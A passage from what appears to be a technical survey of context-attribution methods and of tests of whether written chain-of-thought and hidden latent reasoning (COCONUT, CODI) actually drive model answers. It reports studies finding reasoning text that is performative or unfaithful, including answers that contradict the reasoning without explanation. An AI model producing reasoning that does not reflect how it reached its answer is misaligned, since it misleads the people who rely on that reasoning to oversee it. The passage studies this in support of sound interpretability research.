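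The tests covered two models that answer from documents and one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model with many removals, for both individual tokens and whole sentences, and it consistently beat average attention and gradients. This was also true on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. AT2's coefficients came from removing single tokens but also worked for sentences, and training on a general dataset worked about as well as training on the task itself.

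For the reasoning model, the parts included its intermediate thoughts and any supplied document. AT2 again performed about as well as repeated removal. A high score for a thought means that the final answer would probably become less likely without it, but does not show whether the thought describes how the model reasoned.

The dispute over attention in classifiers was largely about whether one set of attention weights explains a prediction. AT2 uses attention more modestly, to predict the effects of removing parts of the prompt, after learning a coefficient for each head from actual removals. The heads with the largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. These coefficients reflect correlations, so a large one doesn't show that the head carries information to the output.

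AT2 also depends on the model's design. It hides a token by blocking all attention to it. *Jevidence* (2026) points out that some Qwen models have linear-attention layers, which have no attention weights to read or block, so a hidden token would still influence the output.

### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the document describes the Sydney Harbour Bridge instead of an obscure bridge, and the model can produce the opening year from its training alone. Deleting the year from the document may barely change the answer's probability, in which case the sentence containing the year gets a score near zero, as an irrelevant sentence would.

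In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three language models on cybersecurity texts and compared attribution scores before and after. Each of their 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of fine-tuning. Scores fell for the three methods that rely on the response's log-probability, including ContextCite. The ranking of the passages also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to separate familiar passages from new ones, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

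The top-$k$ drop and the LDS can't reveal this problem because they also measure the effects of removal. If the model has memorized the year, removing the sentence changes nothing. A score of zero for the sentence predicts this correctly, so the method does well on both measures.

The low score is correct as an account of what the model needed. It is a mistake by the standard of Trinh and colleagues, who want a passage to score highly if its content helps to answer the question, even when the model also has that content from training. Their separation test is also harsher than it sounds, because the labels only record which passages the model trained on, and the model may still read those passages when it answers.

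In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the documents they are given. They replaced a number in the documents, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the documents, and if it gave the original, it had relied on memory. Across six models with up to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. One model with 7 billion parameters gave the original number in 220 cases when it had no documents, but in 191 of these it gave the false number once it had the altered documents. A model's ability to answer without the documents is therefore poor evidence that it answered from memory when it had them.

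Removal scores barely distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the documents. Given one of each, leave-one-out ranked them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran on one model, was right 51% of the time. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents, and averaged 79%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, one such signal fell from 78% to 65% when the researchers considered only numbers the model already knew, so it partly detects whether the model knows the number rather than whether it used the documents. Citations didn't help either, because in the four larger models 89% to 100% of the answers from memory cited a document.

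Changing a fact in the document is a better test than removing it because memory and document then lead to different answers. The result still depends on the size of the change. The 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were moved by two to five years, and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. A model may read the document and reject an absurd date, which this test counts as an answer from memory.

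### Influence through earlier output

Removal scores can also miss a part of the prompt that affected the output through text the model had already written. Suppose a prompt has two sentences: "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. How many are left after it sells 20?" The model writes "12 × 8 − 20 = 76" and then "There are 76 pens left." To explain the last sentence, leave-one-out deletes the first sentence of the prompt but keeps the calculation. The model can copy 76 from the calculation, so the deleted sentence seems to matter little.

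Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the missing paths. They apply an ordinary attribution method to every generated sentence, with the prompt and all earlier output as the input. Negative scores become zero, and the remaining scores for each generated sentence are rescaled to sum to one. For the pens, the result might be:

| Influence on | First prompt sentence | Second prompt sentence | Calculation |
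|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| Final answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The direct scores suggest that the two prompt sentences matter equally and only slightly. As in ALTI+, the influence along an indirect path is the product of its steps, though here the path runs through the model's output instead of its layers. The total for the first sentence is

$$0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.66$$

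and for the second it is $0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.34$. With $A$ for the full table of direct influences, the totals over paths of every length are $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$.

Walker and Ewetz tried this with five attribution methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In deletion tests on math problems, the graph did better than direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. They also checked whether the scores were spread fairly evenly over the sentences needed to solve each problem. With simple deletion as the underlying method, the graph raised the share of needed sentences that received a roughly equal portion from 0.26 to 0.44 on Llama 3 8B. This result is weaker evidence, since a model doesn't have to depend equally on every sentence a person would need.

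Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that the graph is a simplified model of influence. Multiplying along a path assumes that each step used whatever the prompt contributed to the step before it. If an instruction to be polite affected only the wording around the calculation, and the answer used only the number, the product would still give the instruction credit for the answer. The rescaling also obscures the problem of prior knowledge, because it makes the prompt's total share equal to one for every output, even when the model relied mostly on memory.

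*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also adds up direct and indirect paths for models that reason about images. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the log-probability of the reasoning and the answer together, so a prompt word gets credit for its effect on either. It masks all the chosen prompt words at once, measures the total change, and divides it among the words in one backward pass through the model. Words that made the response less likely get negative scores. In one of two deletion tests, DeltaTrace did better than six other methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. Its scores always add up to the measured change, but they depend on the rule chosen to divide it. For example, when two quantities inside the model change together, the method splits their joint effect equally, and another rule would give different scores with the same total.

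### Cost, access and what the methods establish

Several methods aim to reduce the computation needed for removal or make it more informative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove each sentence once, like leave-one-out, but compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. They compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the sentence and add it up over the response. This can detect a sentence whose removal changes the probabilities of alternative tokens without making the chosen ones much less likely. But the divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence made the response more or less likely.

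The top-scoring sentence from Li and colleagues' method matched the marked evidence about 11% more often on average than those of earlier methods. This measures plausibility. They also report speedups of up to three times, but the speedup depends on document length. On the dataset with the longest documents, which average 94 sentences, their method needs about 94 runs, compared with 32 or 256 for the two versions of ContextCite they tested.

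*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with shortcuts such as running a smaller model instead of the original, which makes the results somewhat less faithful. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of runs needed depends only on the error the user will accept, not on the length of the prompt, provided that the joint effects of fading out several tokens shrink fast enough as the number of tokens grows. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives, and their experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters.

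The main options compare as follows:

| Method | Access needed | Cost per response | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a given response | One run per part | Removing this part alone makes the response less likely |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given response | 32 or more runs | Removing this part makes the response less likely, averaged over what else is missing |
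| AT2 | Attention weights, and removals for training | Less than one run, after about 64,000 for training | Attention predicts that removal would matter |
| Jensen-Shannon | Probabilities of all next tokens | One run per sentence | Removal changes the model's predictions, in either direction |
| Attribution graph | Depends on the underlying method | That method applied to every generated sentence | Estimated influence, direct or through earlier output |
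| DeltaTrace | Weights and internal states | Two runs and one backward pass | A large share of the measured change, under a chosen rule |
| Changing a fact | Text only | One new response per change | Not a score: the answer either follows the change or doesn't |

The choice of attribution method often depends on access to the model. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't provide the token probabilities needed to compare a response with and without its documents. Anyone who can edit the documents can still change a fact in them and query the model again. That works for a date or a name, but many statements contain nothing so easy to change. Abbas and colleagues found a number suitable for this test in roughly 70% of answers to short factual questions, but in only 16.5% of longer explanations.

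## Testing written and hidden reasoning steps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as the explanation of the answer. This written reasoning is easier to test than an alignment, because a tester can edit the text, give the model the edited version, and see whether the answer changes. Some newer models replace the text with hidden vectors, which are much harder to read or edit meaningfully.

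### Reasoning text as a latent variable

Let $x$ be a question, $z$ the reasoning text and $y$ the answer. A model that writes $z$ and then $y$ gives the answer a total probability of

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid x)$$

This has the same form as the sum over alignments in the IBM models, with a text in place of the source positions. Training data often contain questions and correct answers but no reasoning, so $z$ is a latent variable.

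Take the earlier question about a shop that has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 20 pens. Suppose a model could write only three texts, with these invented probabilities:

| Reasoning text | Probability of writing it | Probability of "76" after it | Probability of the text, given "76" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 20 = 76 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 12 + 8 = 20, 20 − 20 = 0 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
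| Let me think about the pens. | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The total probability of "76" is 0.62, and the last column is the posterior from Bayes' rule.

A real model can write too many reasoning texts to sum over. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the lower bound from variational attention, with a distribution $q$ over reasoning texts instead of source positions. The distribution $q$ is a second copy of the model whose prompt includes a correct answer as a hint, which makes it more likely to write reasoning that leads to that answer.

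Training alternates between the two copies. To train $q$, Zhou and colleagues sample texts from the main model, which gets no hint, and check how often each text leads to a correct answer. They train $q$ to produce these texts in proportion to their success. To train the main model, they sample several texts per question from $q$, because several texts give a tighter bound than one. A text gets more weight if it usually leads to a correct answer and the main model could plausibly have written it without the hint.

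Zhou and colleagues also show that two common training methods optimize a related objective. The first is fine-tuning a model on its own texts that ended in a correct answer, and the second is reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Both give more weight to questions the model already answers well. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) applies the same sum to models that reason about images. The method samples several texts, each with its own answer, and chooses the answer with the highest estimated total probability.

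### A useful text need not be a true account

This kind of training rewards a text only for making a correct answer more probable. "Let me think about the pens" contains no calculation, yet the model in the example then answers "76" with a probability of 0.60. It must be getting the answer from the question, which is still in its input. Latent alignment models can similarly bypass the alignment through the decoder's state. Like an alignment, a text can also have a high posterior probability without affecting the answer.

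The hint adds another risk. Because the prompt for $q$ includes the answer, $q$ can write a justification for that answer, and the main model learns from such texts. The weights filter out texts that lead to wrong answers or that the main model would be very unlikely to write, but a text with a wrong step and a correct final answer can still get a high weight.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how reasoning text can be essential to an answer without describing how the model reached it. A model generates each token using only the tokens so far, so these must carry everything that later steps need. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. That person would write down what they need next, which may not be a record of how they worked it out.

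Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), each of which depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs the list of earlier numbers, but the list doesn't contain the formula. The program could also store every number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract the ten before each calculation. Changing the 15 would change the result, which would correctly show that the program uses the list, but someone who took the 15 to mean fifteen rather than five would still misunderstand it.

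A good test therefore checks *how* the answer changes. If someone changes 96 to 98 in the reasoning about pens and the answer becomes 78, the model has used the number the way a person would. If it becomes 31, we learn only that the edit affected the answer.

### Altering, cutting and replacing written steps

Suppose the model wrote "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 20 = 76." Editing only the first step tells us little, because the model can copy 76 from the second. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, and attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids the problem by corrupting one step and deleting everything after it. The answer then has to come from the question,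 the earlier steps and the corrupted step. But the model can no longer correct the error in a later step, as it might in normal use.

A simpler test is to cut a model's reasoning short and make it answer immediately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with the large open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science. At each cutoff, they compared the forced answer with the judgement of another language model, which read the same partial text and reported whether the text had reached an answer yet.

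On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers usually matched the final answer from the start, long before the text indicated one. On GPQA-Diamond, they started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the two curves rose. A value near zero means that each stretch of text added about as much to the forced answers as to the other model's judgements. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's hidden states. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

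So on easy questions, most of the text was unnecessary. This doesn't prove that the text has no effect when it is present, because the model produces a forced answer without the rest of the text.

Replacing steps tests that more directly. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each step, they used the hidden states to estimate the probability of the correct answer. Replacing steps written after this estimate had settled lowered accuracy by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing other steps lowered it by about 0.02. The difference is in the expected direction, but even the larger drop is only two percentage points, so redundancy seems to limit this test too.

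In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) instead replaced the start of the reasoning. For each of 7,186 problems, in areas from mathematics and code to law, they had a language model write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The model under test then had to continue from this argument as if it were its own. They tested 12 open-weight models and counted only cases in which the planted argument contradicted the model's own earlier reasoning.

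To count as faithful, a model had to pass two checks. Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless the model explained the change. The planted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because the reasoning and answer disagreed. For example, the reasoning might support one option and the answer give another, with no explanation. Failures were most common in mathematics and code.

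Under this definition, a model fails even if it points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, even though that would be good reasoning. The 49.7% may therefore be somewhat too high. Outsiders can't easily run this test on closed models, since many of them check whether anyone has edited the reasoning.

### Feeding hidden vectors back

COCONUT (from "chain of continuous thought") and CODI are two methods in which the model reasons without picking tokens. At each reasoning step, its last hidden vector becomes its next input:

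$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

$F$ is the Transformer and $h_t$ is its last-layer vector at the latest position. COCONUT uses this vector unchanged, so $g$ is the identity, while CODI passes it through a small network. After a fixed number of steps, often six, a marker switches the model back to text and it writes its answer. In the pens example, it would write only "76", and the 96 would be encoded only in a vector, if at all. These steps are deterministic, so each question has a single $z$ and there is no sum to compute.

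COCONUT and CODI both learn from written reasoning, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*. COCONUT starts with a model that writes all its steps, and training replaces them with vectors one step at a time until no written steps are left. CODI trains a model to reason both in text and in vectors, and trains the hidden states at a key token to match between the two.

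Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared the methods on arithmetic word problems using the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The model got 16.8% right when trained to answer directly and 41.6% with written reasoning, which used 31 tokens per problem. It got 33.1% with COCONUT, which used 9 tokens, and 42.2% with CODI, which used 12.

### Reading steps out of the vectors

One way to read a hidden vector is to apply the matrix that normally produces token probabilities and see which tokens rank highest. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The top tokens for three of COCONUT's vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

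Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for such solutions automatically, using numbers from the question and the ten highest-ranking tokens of each vector. They found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8%. When the search could not use numbers from the question, the share with a complete correct solution fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, so their vectors mostly contain intermediate results and not whole equations.

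Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, report much lower figures, 19% for COCONUT and 38% for CODI. They required every intermediate result to be a top-ranking token, in the right order, and counted all problems, including those the model got wrong, so the two sets of figures are compatible.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed as the arithmetic predicts. For COCONUT with GPT-2, they verified a complete solution in 67% of correct answers when they required all three changes to each step to produce the predicted result. This is good evidence that a vector contains the result of a calculation on those numbers. They note that it doesn't show that the answer depends on the vector.

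Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that the hidden vectors are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". They trained a linear map to predict, from the hidden vectors for a step, the hidden state that a model has after writing the corresponding step as text. The predictions' cosine similarity to the real states was 0.61 higher than that of the unmapped vectors.

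However, the map predicts a hidden state rather than the words of the step. When Chang and colleagues read words directly from the vectors, the top token was right 38% of the time. Their baseline is also weak. The vectors and the written steps both come from the same question, so a map trained on the hidden state at the end of the question might predict the written steps nearly as well. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the later vectors add.

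In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control version of COCONUT with the same training stages but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors the model feeds back. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results were easier to find in this control than in CODI.

They also tested ProsQA, a set of puzzles about following links through a graph. COCONUT's vectors at first spread probability over several next nodes, then concentrate it on those that lead to the target. COCONUT's developers interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores many paths at once. The control showed the same pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search. It could still be a sign of useful computation, since the control also computes something at those positions.

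### Testing whether the answer uses the vectors

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the hidden steps when testing the models. These are the percentages of correct answers, all with GPT-2:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| COCONUT, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
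| Learned tokens instead of vectors | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the graph puzzles, COCONUT's vectors appear to contain a search, but the model does just as well without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same on ProsQA and on PrOntoQA, another set of logic puzzles. COCONUT and CODI gave almost the same answers with no hidden steps, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their text.

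On arithmetic, COCONUT and CODI clearly depend on the vectors, but the drop overstates how much the vectors contribute. Without them, COCONUT scores 7.7%, well below the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from GPT-2 trained to answer directly. By the end of its training, COCONUT always has vectors, so removing them gives it unfamiliar input. The version with mixed stages improved without the vectors, possibly because its training kept returning to stages with written steps, so it may have gone back to writing them.

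Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this disadvantage by training models that can answer directly, with text, or with vectors. In these models, COCONUT's vectors changed arithmetic accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with answering directly. CODI's vectors raised it by 5.9 points with GPT-2 and lowered it by 2.4 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. So a model may need its vectors because of how it was trained, even if the same network could have learned to answer without them.

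Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set the vectors of hidden reasoning to zero one at a time. For several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on arithmetic, but mostly less than 10% on commonsense questions. Stronger base models changed their answers less often. They also measured how changing one step affects later ones. In written reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next, while in hidden reasoning the influence often skipped steps, sometimes going from an early vector straight to the last. Reading the vectors in order, like lines of text, could therefore mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

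In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared COCONUT with written reasoning in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They shifted the hidden states until a classifier no longer labeled a harmful request as harmful, then checked whether the model's response changed. In two Llama models, shifting the states of the written reasoning changed the response for 50% and 58% of requests, compared with 5% and 0% for COCONUT's vectors. In the other two models, shifting the written reasoning's states also had little effect, changing 12% of responses. A similar test on the model's personality showed a clearer contrast in all four models.

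They also gave models the reasoning from a different question. Two other teams ran tests of this kind:

| Where the reasoning came from | Effect measured | Written steps | Hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another MMLU question (Zhang and colleagues) | Answer changes | 53–75% | 8–23% |
| Another problem (Chang and colleagues) | Answer changes | 95% | 2.5% |
| The same problem with one number changed (Ouali and colleagues) | Answer matches the changed problem | 97% | 7% (COCONUT), 32% (CODI) |

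All three papers found that answers follow written reasoning far more than hidden vectors. Chang and colleagues still call the vectors faithful, while Zhang and colleagues call them uninterpretable placeholders, though their results differ much less than their conclusions.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless interpret their swap as successfully transferring a plan, because the model moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written text. But if a model can only move towards or away from that answer, random changes would move it towards the answer about 50% of the time. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of their models' answers.

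Their best evidence is that small edits to an early vector, chosen to favor a particular answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1% of the answers. This shows that the vectors can influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that they normally do, because the edits target a known answer, and similar edits to other parts of the input might work too. On the graph puzzles, Aswal and colleagues also found that strongly amplifying certain directions in COCONUT's vectors changed answers, although removing the vectors had almost no effect. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that the labels "used" and "not used" are too coarse.

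### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The vectors matter most in arithmetic, where the model needs intermediate results, and hardly at all in logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on PrOntoQA, one of the datasets on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors unnecessary, then tested the models on harmful requests, personality and MMLU. The training therefore hardly required the models to use their vectors, and none of the tests focused on multi-step arithmetic. COCONUT also had only five vectors to perturb, while written reasoning usually has many more tokens. The results are sound evidence about those models, but weak evidence that hidden vectors are placeholders in general.

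The base model also matters. COCONUT doubled GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy compared with answering directly, and removing its vectors changed at least 28% of the answers in the tests by Aswal and colleagues. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, Ouali and colleagues found that COCONUT answered 36.1% of problems correctly, compared with 35.0% for direct answers. Its vectors may have contained little useful information, which would help to explain the 7% in the table.

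The swap with one changed number is also harder for hidden reasoning than it looks, because the result counts against a model if its vectors contain a wrong answer to the changed problem. After the first training stage, a model trained with Ouali and colleagues' own method, which rivals COCONUT and CODI, followed the swapped reasoning in 40% of all pairs, but in 91% of the pairs where it had answered both versions correctly beforehand. The figures for COCONUT and CODI would probably rise too. Written reasoning has an advantage on this test because it usually ends with the answer. A model can score 97% by copying the last number, without depending on any of the earlier steps.

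The tests also measure different things. Setting a vector to zero shows whether removing it disturbs the model, while swapping it shows whether its content affects the answer. This may be why Li, Bai and colleagues found COCONUT more sensitive than CODI, while Ouali and colleagues found that COCONUT followed swapped vectors much less than CODI did.

None of these tests measures whether a person can read the vectors. The method of Ouali and colleagues shows that what a person can read from them may differ from how the model uses them. A separate decoder turns the hidden reasoning into written steps. After the full training, the decoded steps reached the correct answer in 62.6% of problems, but the model answered only 59.1% correctly from the same hidden reasoning. So in at least some problems the decoded steps were correct but the model gave a different answer, and the steps would mislead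 a person who read them as an explanation of that answer.

A more convincing test would combine decoding with swapping a single vector. Suppose that one vector in the pen problem decodes as 96. With 13 boxes instead of 12, the corresponding vector should decode as 104. A tester could put this second vector in place of the first in the original problem and let the model recompute the later vectors. If the answer changed from 76 to 84, the test would show that the vector contains the number of pens and that the model uses that number to reach its answer.
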